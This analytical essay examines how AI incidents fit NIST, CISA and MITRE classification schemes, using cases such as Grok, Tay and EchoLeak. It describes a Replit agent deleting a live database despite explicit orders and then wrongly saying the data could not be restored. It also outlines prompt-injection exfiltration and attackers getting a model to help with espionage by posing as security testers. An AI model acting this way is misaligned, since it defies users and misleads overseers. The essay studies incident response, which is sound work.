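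On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In an explanation printed by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said it violated the company's internal policies and bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The company named nobody and gave no technical details.

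If that account is right, the episode passes both tests. The prompt is part of an information system, and someone changed it without authorization, which is a loss of integrity. Bypassing the review also violated a procedure that controls who can alter the system.

Two months later Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed its own software update, saying it had brought back a set of obsolete instructions on the night of 7 July (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

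The company's investigators traced the trouble to particular lines by experiment (Willison 2025 also reproduces their explanation). These lines included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Together they led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread. PolitiFact reports that xAI had also revised Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, after Musk announced that the bot had improved "significantly".

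xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. The people who changed the system were entitled to change it, so its integrity was intact in the security sense, and the outage came from xAI's own decision to switch the bot off. On the narrow reading, July was a bad software release and not a security incident.

Grok's July posts could count as a security incident if some of them resulted from attacks by hostile users. Musk wrote at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that such users were manipulating it. But Engadget reports that Grok also produced Nazi references without any prompting, and the instructions that xAI identified would have affected ordinary conversations too.

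The databases sort the two episodes by harm, which largely removes the contrast between them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072* covers the May episode and lists X users, public discourse and Black South Africans as the harmed parties. The software that applies the MIT categories labelled it misinformation, with a human cause and an intentional outcome, although those categories include a domain for privacy and security. The editors list the July episode as a similar incident. The July episode has 34 reports and the May episode has 22, so the one that the NIST definition leaves out attracted more coverage.

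A responder can defend the NIST distinction on the grounds that the two causes need different responses. After an unauthorised change, the company has to find out who made it, how they got past the review and whether they changed anything else. After a faulty update, it has to improve its testing before release. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI promised in May to stop its employees changing the prompt without review, which would not have stopped an update that xAI itself approved. xAI also promised a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers, which would have been just as useful in July because it was less specific to the cause.

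A more serious difficulty is that the classification depends on the company's own account. Outsiders could read what Grok posted, but only xAI knew who had permission to edit the prompt. An earlier case shows how unclear such permission can be. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

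Whether the February change was unauthorised depends on whether xAI required confirmation at the time, which Babuschkin's remark does not make clear. Without such a requirement, the employee used permitted access badly but did not break a procedure. A company has some reason to call a change "unauthorised" because the word shifts blame to one person, though using it also amounts to admitting that the company's controls failed.

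### The Replit deletion

In the Grok case, the question was whether a person had authority to change the system. A coding agent's deletion of a customer's database in July 2025 raised a different question: whether the agent had authority to act, or whether an agent can have authority at all.

Replit sells a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nobody is supposed to change the working system. The agent then told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

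In SaaStr's account, which gives the customer's side, Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. SaaStr says enforcing this freeze was "simply impossible" on Replit at the time. The platform used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it, so it did not have to bypass any technical barrier to delete the records.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. NDTV reports that he also promised a refund and an investigation.

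The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin. It noted that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that "production" overstated the status of a quickly built trial project, and that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature. These are fair points about who was careless, but they matter less to whether the deletion was an incident, because the definition has no minimum size and no exception for customers who haven't read the documentation. The missing prompts are a bigger problem, because the classification depends on what Lemkin had told the agent.

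Both databases recorded the case as an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page lists it with the phrase "unauthorized destructive commands". The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives "permanent data loss" among its reasons for recording an incident, although Lemkin recovered the data. The recovery makes no difference under the NIST definition, because the data was unavailable until then.

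The remaining condition, "without lawful authority", can plausibly be read in two ways. One is that having access to a system gives authority to use it. Replit and Lemkin had given the agent working access to the database, and it used that access. A badly written script that wiped the same records would be a bug, and most people would not call it a security incident. The other reading is that authority depends on instructions. An employee who wiped a database after eleven orders not to touch it would have acted without authority, and no security team would accept a valid password as an excuse.

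The second answer is better. Security practice has long distinguished what people are able to do from what they are allowed to do, and the 2012 category of improper usage exists for authorised users who break the rules. The answer is weaker in one respect, because an employee who disobeys an order has understood it, and nobody can be sure that the agent's failure was of that kind. Its statement that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, since a language model generated that text when Lemkin questioned it. The freeze may have stopped affecting the model's output before the deletion, in which case the comparison with the faulty script is closer than it looks.

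The violation test helps only a little. A freeze on changes could be a security procedure if an organisation had adopted it as one, but Lemkin's consisted of messages in a chat. If SaaStr had put the same words in a written policy, the case for an incident would be stronger, even though the agent would have behaved the same way. On balance, the deletion probably counts as an incident. Lemkin lost access to his data through an action he had expressly forbidden, and he needed to stop the damage and restore a backup, as any victim of a destructive attack would.

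### NIST's two kinds of AI incident

By 2026 NIST was trying to classify such cases itself. At a workshop in May, NIST staff members Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*. An AI cybersecurity incident is an attack on an AI (the AI is the object), while an AI-induced incident is one in which an AI's misuse or malfunction causes harm (the AI is the subject).

A playbook by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners gives a working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. The definition repeats the jeopardy test almost word for word but omits the violation test. It covers the AI system, the information stored on it, and "any other system enabled and/or created by the AI system". The playbook's examples include model theft, training data poisoning and prompt injection.

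An AI-induced incident is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm, a definition worded much like the OECD's. Raunak and Cihon include malicious uses, such as getting a model's help with a bioweapon, and malfunctions, such as false output and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions. They add that NIST might limit the harms to those affecting national security and public safety. That limit would exclude most of the discriminatory decisions in the databases, and probably the July Grok episode.

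The split supports the narrow reading of the 2025 definition, because NIST would have much less need for a second category if every unlawful output were already a cybersecurity incident. Raunak and Cihon plan separate work on each category, with updates to cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and new recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

The boundary between the two categories is still rough, as expected in slides meant to sketch a problem. Raunak and Cihon summarise the first category as "Adversarial compromise of security properties of AI", but its working definition does not require an adversary. They summarise the second as harm "aside from compromise of security properties". A chatbot that accidentally reveals private records fits neither summary, because it compromises a security property without an adversary, but it does fit the working definition of an AI cybersecurity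 incident. The Replit deletion fits both working definitions, because the agent had helped to create the system whose data it deleted.

At the same workshop, Nelson made a related distinction between three roles an AI system can play in an incident. It can be the victim, a deceiver that an attacker uses to write more convincing phishing emails, for example, or a force-multiplier that carries out a whole campaign. He places deception outside the working definition that NIST shares with CISA, but the guide still covers it. If a company's staff give away their passwords in reply to an AI-written email, the company has an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and its response team may never learn that a model wrote the message. Nelson leaves open what guidance would suit cases in which only the attacker uses AI.

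### Control incidents

Neither of the May categories was written mainly for agents like Replit's. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which is guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It includes a definition that closely fits cases like Replit's. "Super intelligence" in the title is the US administration's current term for AI in general.

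A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these limits, explicitly or implicitly, to define the agent's task or maintain human oversight. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the organisation. A control near-miss stops short of an incident but presents a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. This is wider than the NIST guide's "imminent" because it includes foreseeable risks that are not about to materialise.

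The Replit deletion clearly fits, because the agent took a significant action that nobody had asked for and that broke an explicit limit Lemkin had set. Whether the agent had "lawful authority" no longer matters. The word "implicit" would probably cover the case even without the eleven warnings, because hardly anyone who uses a coding assistant means to let it erase live data. It is not obvious whether Lemkin or Replit was the operator, but both objected to what happened.

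The three agencies compare their definition with the 2025 edition's in a footnote. They explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One occurrence can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without direction. But the two classes are "not coextensive", and the agencies' examples of control incidents outside the cyber domain include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised use of physical machinery.

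Another footnote defines "uninstructed" to mean that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action, so whatever an agent does because of a prompt injection counts as instructed. Suppose an email assistant forwards its owner's entire inbox to a stranger. If it was following instructions hidden in one of the messages, this is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. If it did so while trying to complete some unrelated task, this is a control incident and very likely a cybersecurity incident too. The two cases look the same to the owner until somebody finds the hidden instructions.

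This rule suits an organisation that wants to know whether its agents stay within their limits, because obeying a forged instruction is a different fault from exceeding a genuine one. It works less well when instructions are vague. If a user asks an agent to tidy up a project and it deletes a folder of old drafts, people will disagree about whether the user's instruction covered the deletion.

The definitions divide the cases as follows:

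| Case | Cybersecurity incident, 2025 edition | AI cybersecurity incident | AI-induced incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Yes, on xAI's account | Yes, if an insider counts as an adversary | No, since it began with a security compromise | No, since the prompt directed it |
| Grok, July 2025 | No | No | Yes, unless NIST limits the harms | No, since the prompt directed it |
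| Replit deletion | Probably | On the wording, though there was no adversary | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant forwards an inbox because of hidden text | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent buys shares nobody asked for | Only if it breaks a security or acceptable use policy | No | Yes, if somebody loses by it | Yes |

### Misuse and guardrails

Misuse is the type whose classification varies most. McGregor counts some misuse of hosted models as a security incident, on the principle that "Misuse maps to security in the presence of guardrails". Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop a model from answering certain requests.

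The argument fits the 2025 definition quite well. A user who writes prompts that get past a model's filters has broken the provider's acceptable use policy, which satisfies the violation test, and has defeated a control the provider installed. The provider can also respond much as it would to an intruder, by closing the account, repairing the filter and warning other companies. McGregor observes that companies collaborate on security, whereas records of accidents can expose them to product liability. Companies might therefore report more misuse if it were called a security matter.

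Raunak and Cihon classify incidents differently. They count it as misuse when a state uses several accounts with an AI provider to run cyberattacks. If the provider forbids this, it is a security incident under McGregor's rule, but Raunak and Cihon call it an AI-induced incident. They also list training an uncensored model on another model's outputs (distillation) as misuse. A provider might well call that model theft, which is one of their examples of an AI cybersecurity incident.

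McGregor's rule has the odd consequence that the same loss can count as a security incident in one case and not in another. Suppose a fraudster clones a grandson's voice and persuades his grandmother to send money. If the fraudster tricked a hosted service that forbids cloning without consent, the service has had a security incident, but it has not if it has no such rule. If the fraudster instead downloaded a model with open weights, which anyone can run on their own computer, there may be no host, account or working guardrail, so nobody has had a security incident.

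Whether an act counts as a security incident often depends on the owner's rules. Downloading a file, for example, is a breach if the owner restricted access to it but not if the owner published it. This way of defining incidents is useful to an AI provider, which needs to know when somebody has beaten its controls, but the resulting counts don't measure harm. A company could reduce its incident count by removing rules from its acceptable use policy. If fraudsters moved from hosted services to downloaded models, security would appear to improve even if they committed just as much fraud.

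The rule also leaves some doubt about how much of a guardrail it requires. A provider may forbid voice cloning in its terms of service but do nothing to prevent it, so the model clones a voice for a fraudster who simply asks. This meets the violation test, because breaking an acceptable use policy is enough. But the fraudster has not defeated any control, and the provider's security team has nothing to fix until the company decides to build a filter that enforces the policy.

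## Assigning an attack vector and incident type

After declaring an incident, a team has to decide what type it is, because the type determines which procedure to follow. The 2012 edition of SP 800-61 (Cichonski et al.) gives no separate instructions for each attack vector and leaves those to other publications, such as NIST's guide to malware. Identifying the vector is therefore useful if it leads the team to the right instructions. For attacks on AI systems, it often leads to only some of the instructions the team needs, and failures with no attacker may have no vector.

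### What each vector covers

The table gives NIST's meaning for each vector in the 2012 edition, and an AI case that would fit it.

| Vector | NIST's meaning, with examples | An AI case that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| External or removable media | An attack from removable media or a peripheral device, such as malicious code on an infected USB stick | A USB stick carries documents with hidden instructions for the office's AI assistant |
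| Attrition | An attack that uses brute force to compromise, degrade or destroy a system, such as a flood of traffic or repeated password guessing | A flood of requests makes a chatbot unusable |
| Web | An attack from a website or web-based application, such as a page that installs malware through a browser flaw | A web page contains hidden instructions for AI agents that read it |
| Email | An attack through a message or attachment, such as exploit code disguised as a document | A message contains hidden instructions for the recipient's assistant |
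| Impersonation | An attack that replaces something benign with something malicious, such as spoofing, a rogue wireless access point or SQL injection | Somebody uploads a tampered model under a trusted developer's name |
| Improper usage | An authorised user's breach of the acceptable use policy, if no vector above applies, such as installing file-sharing software that leads to a loss of sensitive data | An employee pastes client files into a public chatbot against company rules |
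| Loss or theft of equipment | The loss or theft of a device or storage medium, such as a laptop, smartphone or authentication token | A thief takes a laptop that holds an unreleased model |
| Other | An attack that fits none of the above | Stickers on a road sign make a self-driving car misread it |

The list sorts attack vectors by several different criteria. Media, web and email are channels, attrition and impersonation are methods, and improper usage depends on who broke which rule. One attack can therefore match two vectors. Cichonski and colleagues give only one rule for choosing between them, which is that improper usage applies only when none of the vectors listed above it does.

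SQL injection shows how NIST's attack vectors overlap. An attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and the database runs them as if they came from the site itself. The attack arrives over the web, but NIST lists it under impersonation. Prompt injection is similar, because a model follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to read. A handler could use the guide to justify filing every prompt injection under impersonation, by analogy with SQL injection, or filing each one under email or web, depending on how it arrived.

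### NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI

NIST has a separate and much more detailed vocabulary for attacks on AI. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. They treat predictive AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The main attacks are these:

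- **Evasion**: the attacker alters an input so that a working model gets it wrong. In well-known cases, models have mistaken stop signs for speed limit signs and misidentified people wearing glasses.
- **Poisoning**: the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, so that the finished system misbehaves.
- **Privacy attacks**: the attacker uses the model to learn about its training data. In membership inference, for example, the aim is to find out whether a particular person's record was in it.
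- **Model theft**: the attacker works out enough about a model from its answers to copy it. Vassilev and colleagues call this model extraction and list it with the privacy attacks.
- **Prompt injection**: the injection is direct if the attacker types the instructions, and indirect if the model picks them up from a web page, a message or a file.
- **Attacks on agents**: the attacker manipulates an AI agent in order to use its tools and accounts.

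The taxonomy's index groups attacks by what they achieve. For generative AI, the headings are availability violations, integrity violations, privacy compromises, misuse violations and supply chain attacks. The first three correspond closely to the security properties in SP 800-61, with privacy in place of confidentiality.

Each attack has a number and can appear under several headings. Prompt injection is NISTAML.018 under four of the five headings, since an attacker can use it to disable a system, corrupt its output, extract private data or get help the system is supposed to refuse. The numbering is not entirely consistent, because model poisoning has different numbers under availability, integrity and the supply chain. But a team that records NISTAML.018 instead of "web" has at least identified what the attacker did.

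The 2025 edition devotes less than a page to agents. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026 and are taking comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) announced that the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index for them.

### The same channel for different attacks

The next table maps attacks from NIST's taxonomy to the 2012 vectors. NIST has not published such a mapping, and several rows are debatable.

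| Attack | Nearest vector | What the label loses |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with an altered road sign | Other | The model misread its surroundings, and nobody entered a computer system |
| Poisoning through public web pages | Web | The damage happened in training, perhaps months ago, and stays in the model after the pages have gone |
| Tampered model from a public library | Impersonation | Every product built on the model may have the same fault |
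| Membership inference | Web | Each request looked normal, and the answers gave the data away |
| Model theft by mass querying | Attrition, or improper usage if the attacker's requests resemble normal use | The attacker took a copy of the model, and the service may never have slowed down |
| Energy-latency attack, which makes a model do far more computing than usual | Attrition | A few expensive requests may be enough, without a flood of traffic |
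| Direct prompt injection | Web or improper usage | Which safeguard failed |
| Indirect prompt injection | Email, web or removable media | The same weakness lies behind all three |
| Attack on an agent | Whichever channel carried the instructions | What the agent had permission to do, which limits the damage |

Three different attacks can arrive by the web, and each may need a different response. A company might have to repair or replace a model trained on poisoned pages, restrict the detail in the model's answers to limit membership inference, or keep outside text away from the model's instructions to prevent indirect prompt injection. Indirect prompt injection also appears under three vectors, so a company that counted its incidents by vector could have a dozen cases of the same weakness and not notice.

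Labelling ordinary attacks by vector loses information too. "Email" covers both a malicious document and a link to a fake login page, which need different repairs. The label is still useful in the first hour, when the team needs to know which route to block and may not yet know what the attacker exploited. For ordinary software, the team can usually add that information later from the CVE list of software vulnerabilities, but an AI attack may have no entry there.

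### EchoLeak: an email with no malware

EchoLeak is the AI attack that best fits the vector list. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that starts when an outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business text but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the assistant may retrieve the email, follow the instructions and include confidential information in its reply. The reply is formatted so that the employee's own software sends the information to the attacker. The employee does not have to click on anything.

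"Email" is the correct attack vector, since the 2012 definition covers any attack through an email message, and the threat to confidentiality is also clear. But neither of NIST's two examples of an email attack applies, because the message contains no exploit code and no link for the victim to follow. It would not have been "malicious code" under the 2008 types either, unless a handler counted plain English as code when a model acts on it.

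The standard response to a malicious email would help a little. The team would delete the message from every mailbox, and Copilot could then no longer retrieve it. The team would probably also waste time looking for an infected computer and asking who had opened an attachment. Only Microsoft could make the permanent repair, which it did on its own servers in May 2025 without customers having to install anything.

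Reddy and Gujral divide the attack into six steps and match each one to the defence that failed and to security controls in NIST's catalogue. These controls include checking inputs, filtering spam, limiting what a system can reach, restricting where information can flow and keeping audit records. The email vector describes only the first step. The attacker could have sent the instructions in a document instead, and the other five steps would have been much the same.

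A customer could describe the EchoLeak attack quite well by recording "email" as the channel and the CVE number, CVE-2025-32711, for the flaw. This is the main reason EchoLeak fits the old scheme better than most AI attacks.

EchoLeak is also easier to classify than an attack on a customer would be. Reddy and Gujral call it a real-world exploit, but they report no evidence that anybody used it against a customer before Microsoft fixed it. The researchers who found it knew exactly how it worked. A customer who had lost data this way would have had to trace the cause from the leak, and the email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it.

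### Tay: ordinary messages from many people

Tay, a much older chatbot, is harder to classify. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a university case study, the company designed it to talk like a stereotypical young woman and hoped it would become smarter through conversation. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Ingram (2016) reported that one denied the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

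Microsoft described the failure in two ways. In its first statement, which Ingram quotes, the company called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." That sounds like an early problem with a new product. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that Microsoft also blamed trolls who had "attacked" the service. McGregor files Tay under security rather than accidents.

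If it was an attack, four vectors are worth considering:

- **Web** is the most accurate, because the messages came through a web-based application.
- **Attrition** fits the large number of people involved, but they did not overload Tay or break through anything by force.
- **Improper usage** requires an authorised user who breaks the organisation's own policy. Tay's users were members of the public, and sending it a message was what Microsoft had invited them to do.
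- **Other** is available if none of these seems good enough.

"Web" is therefore the best choice, but it explains little about why Tay failed. The messages worked because Microsoft had built a system that learned from strangers, and they would have done little to an older chatbot that only gave scripted replies. NIST's newer taxonomy describes this better, as data poisoning. The incident types in the 2025 edition of SP 800-61 do not help, because the Tay incident was not a data breach, ransomware, an account takeover or a denial of service.

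A deeper problem is that the classification depends on what the users intended. Some were trying to corrupt the bot, and others may only have been curious or habitually rude. If none of them had meant to corrupt it, Tay could have posted the same things, but McGregor's scheme would have classified the incident as an accident. McGregor's choice is still reasonable, since there is good evidence of deliberate abuse. In practice the motive may matter less, because Microsoft would have needed to control what Tay learned from the public either way.

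### One espionage campaign, two correct codes

It is unclear which code is right for the Tay case, but two codes are right for a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases.

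The attackers told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and, in its plain-language summary, that humans intervened in perhaps four to six critical decisions per intrusion campaign. The tools were mostly open-source security programs. The AI also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

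For an organisation the attackers broke into, this was a conventional intrusion. Anthropic's worked example begins with a weakness in a target's server, so that victim would probably choose "web" as the attack vector. Another victim might choose "attrition" if the attackers got in by guessing passwords. In either case the team would have to close the hole, change the stolen passwords and find out what the attackers had taken, just as it would if a human had carried out every step.

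Improper usage is the better attack vector for Anthropic's part of the incident. People with working accounts used them for a forbidden purpose, which is close to the definition of that vector, and nobody broke into Anthropic's systems. A handler could also argue for impersonation, which takes precedence over improper usage, because the attackers pretended to be defenders. But NIST's examples of impersonation are technical, such as a false wireless access point, and the most important response was to ban the accounts, which fits improper usage.

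Both organisations would have classified the incident correctly, but their records would be difficult to connect. The label "web" does not indicate that an AI ran the attack, and "improper usage" does not indicate that a government agency lost data. "Improper usage" is particularly vague, since it also covers an employee who installs file-sharing software. Someone who combined the records would count one campaign as several unrelated incidents.

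This is a reasonable result for a guide that helps each organisation with its own work. The victim and the AI provider have different jobs, and a shared code would not help either of them. But the guide's model of who is involved leaves out a provider whose customer is the attacker. Nelson and colleagues point out that a service provider may notice an attack before its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them, but they mean a provider that works for the victim. Anthropic was supplying the attacker, and the victims depended on it to find and notify them. It notified those it thought appropriate, but its report names none of them, so outsiders cannot match its account to any victim's.

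Providers now deal with many such cases. Malpedia, a malware reference site run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists 37 of Anthropic's group codes under the company's September 2026 report on misuse. If all 37 went under "improper usage", the label would not help Anthropic's staff tell them apart.

### What MITRE ATLAS adds

MITRE's ATLAS knowledge base lets analysts record more than a single label for an incident. An introduction by BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, explains its structure. *Tactics* are the attacker's goals, and *techniques* are the methods, each with an identifier such as AML.T0051. *Case studies* apply the techniques to documented incidents, and *mitigations* are the defences for each technique. ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, so many security teams already know how to use it.

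ATLAS describes an attack as a series of steps, which is its most useful difference from the 2012 vectors. Its case study of Tay, which PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces, has four steps, four techniques and no linked CVE entries, and names users of the web forum 4chan as the attackers. A team that relied on vectors and CVE numbers would have recorded "web" as the vector and left the CVE field empty, whereas ATLAS can describe what the attackers did without reference to a software flaw.

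Even the ATLAS entry on poisoned training data, which PromptRiskDB also reproduces, fits Tay imperfectly. It describes an attacker planting a weakness that may be hard to detect and that particular inputs trigger later, whereas Tay's corruption was immediate and visible to everyone on Twitter. But the entry also lists six mitigations, which would give an incident handler more practical help than the label "web".

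ATLAS is better for reconstructing how an attack unfolded, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks is better for naming the security property that the attack damaged. Both add information that the attack vector leaves out, but neither replaces it, because the team still has to know which channel to block.

### Failures with no attacker

All three vocabularies are designed to describe attacks. ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design flaws can cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", but put them outside the scope of their taxonomy. In the 2012 list, six of the eight definitions begin with "an attack"; the exceptions are improper usage and the loss or theft of equipment.

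Those two exceptions cover the accidents that security teams usually saw in 2012. An employee who carelessly shares a confidential file has broken a policy, and one who leaves a laptop on a train has lost a device. The list has a place for both of these human errors, but not for errors made by a system that is operating with everyone's permission.

A support chatbot that shows one customer another's address has caused a cybersecurity incident under the 2025 definition, yet nobody attacked it, the customer broke no rule by asking a question, and no equipment is missing. A handler choosing among the eight attack vectors would pick "other", but even that is strictly wrong, because Cichonski and colleagues define "other" as an attack that fits nowhere else.

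The same applies to Replit's agent when it deleted Jason Lemkin's database, and to control incidents in general. NIST, NSA and CISA do not count actions that an adversary directed as control incidents, so a control incident cannot begin with an attack on the agent. It therefore always falls under "other", unless somebody broke the rules by running the agent.

The handler needs a procedure, and "other" does not lead to one. A vector identifies a route to block, so leaving the field empty would be accurate when there was no attacker, but the handler would still have no procedure to follow. Using "other" also makes the totals useless, because it would group a leaked address, a deleted database and a road sign with stickers on it, which have different causes and would need different people to fix them. The category was tolerable when it held a few unusual incidents, but it could become one of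 the largest in an organisation that relies heavily on AI agents.

### Letting organisations write their own types

The 2025 edition avoids this problem by leaving the list to each organisation. Nelson and colleagues suggest playbooks, which set out the steps for a given situation. Without waiting for a new edition, a bank that uses an AI assistant could create types called "prompt injection", "leak by the assistant" and "agent exceeded its limits", and write a playbook for each.

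For a single organisation, this is better than the 2012 list because the bank can change its types as the technology changes. A fixed list from 2012 could hardly have included attacks on AI agents, and NIST's new draft on such attacks suggests that a list from 2025 might already need revision.

Without a standard list of attack vectors, it is harder to compare incidents across organisations. If three banks suffered an attack like EchoLeak, one might call it a data breach, another a malicious email and the third a prompt injection. A regulator who collected their totals would not see that all three had the same problem. The old list limited the choices but would not have solved this completely, since a handler could have filed EchoLeak under either email or impersonation.

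The freedom also favours organisations that already understand AI failures, such as large AI developers, which can write good definitions without help. A small clinic that has bought a chatbot probably cannot, and its staff may use the guide's four examples instead, none of which would describe a chatbot giving a wrong dose. Nelson and colleagues allow for further versions of their recommendations, written for narrower audiences such as small businesses or schools, so NIST could help the clinic without bringing back a universal list.

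NIST does not seem to consider its current guidance sufficient. In November 2026, it published a report on its May workshop. The announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update to SP 800-61 among the main areas for future work.

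## Ranking severity

Once a team has identified an incident's type, it knows which procedure to follow, but it may have ten other incidents open. Cichonski and colleagues advised against handling incidents in order of arrival, since no team has the staff for that, and called prioritization perhaps the most critical decision in the process. Nelson and colleagues repeat both points almost word for word. The ranking also affects who hears about an incident, because teams usually report only serious ones to senior managers or a government agency.

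### The levels of 2012

The 2012 edition has three factors, each with four levels. Cichonski and colleagues offer the levels as examples an organisation might use to rate its incidents.

| Factor | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | None | The organisation can provide all its services to all users |
| | Low | It can still provide every critical service to everyone, but less efficiently |
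| | Medium | It can no longer provide a critical service to some of its users |
| | High | It can no longer provide some critical services to anyone |
| Information impact | None | Nobody took, changed, deleted or otherwise compromised any information |
| | Privacy breach | Somebody saw or took sensitive personal data, such as that of taxpayers or employees |
| | Proprietary breach | Somebody saw or took unclassified proprietary information |
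| | Integrity loss | Somebody changed or deleted sensitive or proprietary information |
| Recoverability | Regular | The team can predict the recovery time and has the resources it needs |
| | Supplemented | The team can predict the recovery time but needs more resources |
| | Extended | Nobody can predict the recovery time, and the team needs outside help |
| | Not recoverable | Recovery is impossible, for instance because an attacker has published the data |

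The levels for functional impact and recoverability run from better to worse. The levels for information impact aren't ranked, apart from "none". A team can select several of them at once, and NIST SP 800-61 Revision 2 doesn't rank a privacy breach against an integrity loss. Although it describes information impact as covering availability, it has no level for data that is intact but locked, so a team would have to record that mainly as functional impact.

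The guide calls the first two factors together business impact, and the team weighs that against the effort of recovery. An incident that has stopped an important service and is easy to fix is handled first. If an attacker has already posted gigabytes of sensitive data online, the response team may hand part of the work to a more senior group, which plans how to prevent a repeat and how to warn the people affected. This is a sensible use of a small team's time, but it means permanent harm can get less of the team's attention than reversible harm.

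Nearly all of these levels measure the organisation's own loss. Functional impact is about its services, and recoverability is about its time and money. Cichonski and colleagues acknowledge that users suffer when a service fails, and that stolen data may belong to a partner organisation. The privacy level recognises the people affected most directly, since it names taxpayers, employees and beneficiaries. But in the guide's example of stolen personal data, the lasting damage described is to the organisation's reputation.

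The severity levels don't cover harm to people who are neither users of a system nor subjects of leaked data. AI incident databases often include such people, such as pedestrians hit by robotaxis, applicants rejected by hiring models, and people libeled by chatbots.

### Six factors in 2025

Nelson and colleagues dropped the levels and instead list six example factors. Three carry over from 2012 with little change. *Functional impact* still concerns the organisation's services, *recoverability* concerns the effort it needs to recover, and *data impact* concerns the information it holds, which may be about other people. *Asset criticality* is how much the organisation depends on whatever the incident has affected. The other two, the *stage of observed activity* and *threat actor characterisation*, describe how far an attacker has got and who the attacker is, not anyone's loss. A team dealing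 with a biased model would have to leave both blank.

An organisation's own set of factors can be anything from simple to "incredibly complex". Nelson and colleagues also give a looser rule, under which an organisation decides how fast to respond by considering the incident's scope, likely impact and time-critical nature, and the resources available. None of these considerations is limited to the organisation, and their introduction mentions damage to customers, business partners "and others". A police force could therefore follow the guide by treating any error that might put an innocent person in a cell as time-critical.

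In 2012 Cichonski and colleagues argued that an organisation is best placed to judge the severity of its own incidents, because it knows its own situation. That is true of a stopped service but much less true of harm to outsiders, which the organisation may not hear about until they complain or sue.

### CISA's scoring system

A national agency can't let everybody use a different scale, because it has to compare a break-in at a tax office with one at a power company. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, civilian federal agencies must report an incident within an hour of their main security team identifying it. CISA then has an hour to reply with a tracking number and a risk rating. The rating comes from the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS), which has eight inputs:

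| Input | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Damage to the victim's services | Eight levels, from no impact to the denial of critical services |
| Information impact | Damage to the victim's data | Eight levels, from no impact to the destruction of a critical system |
| Recoverability | Resources needed for recovery | The four levels of 2012 |
| Location of observed activity | How deep in the network the activity was | Seven levels, from the outer edge of the business network to safety systems such as fire suppression, plus "unknown" |
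| Observed activity | What the attacker has done so far | The stages of a US intelligence framework, from preparation to effect |
| Actor characterisation | What kind of attacker it was | CISA's judgement |
| Cross-sector dependency | How far other sectors depend on the victim's | A weighting factor from Homeland Security analyses |
| Potential impact | The national effect if the victim's service stopped completely | CISA's judgement |

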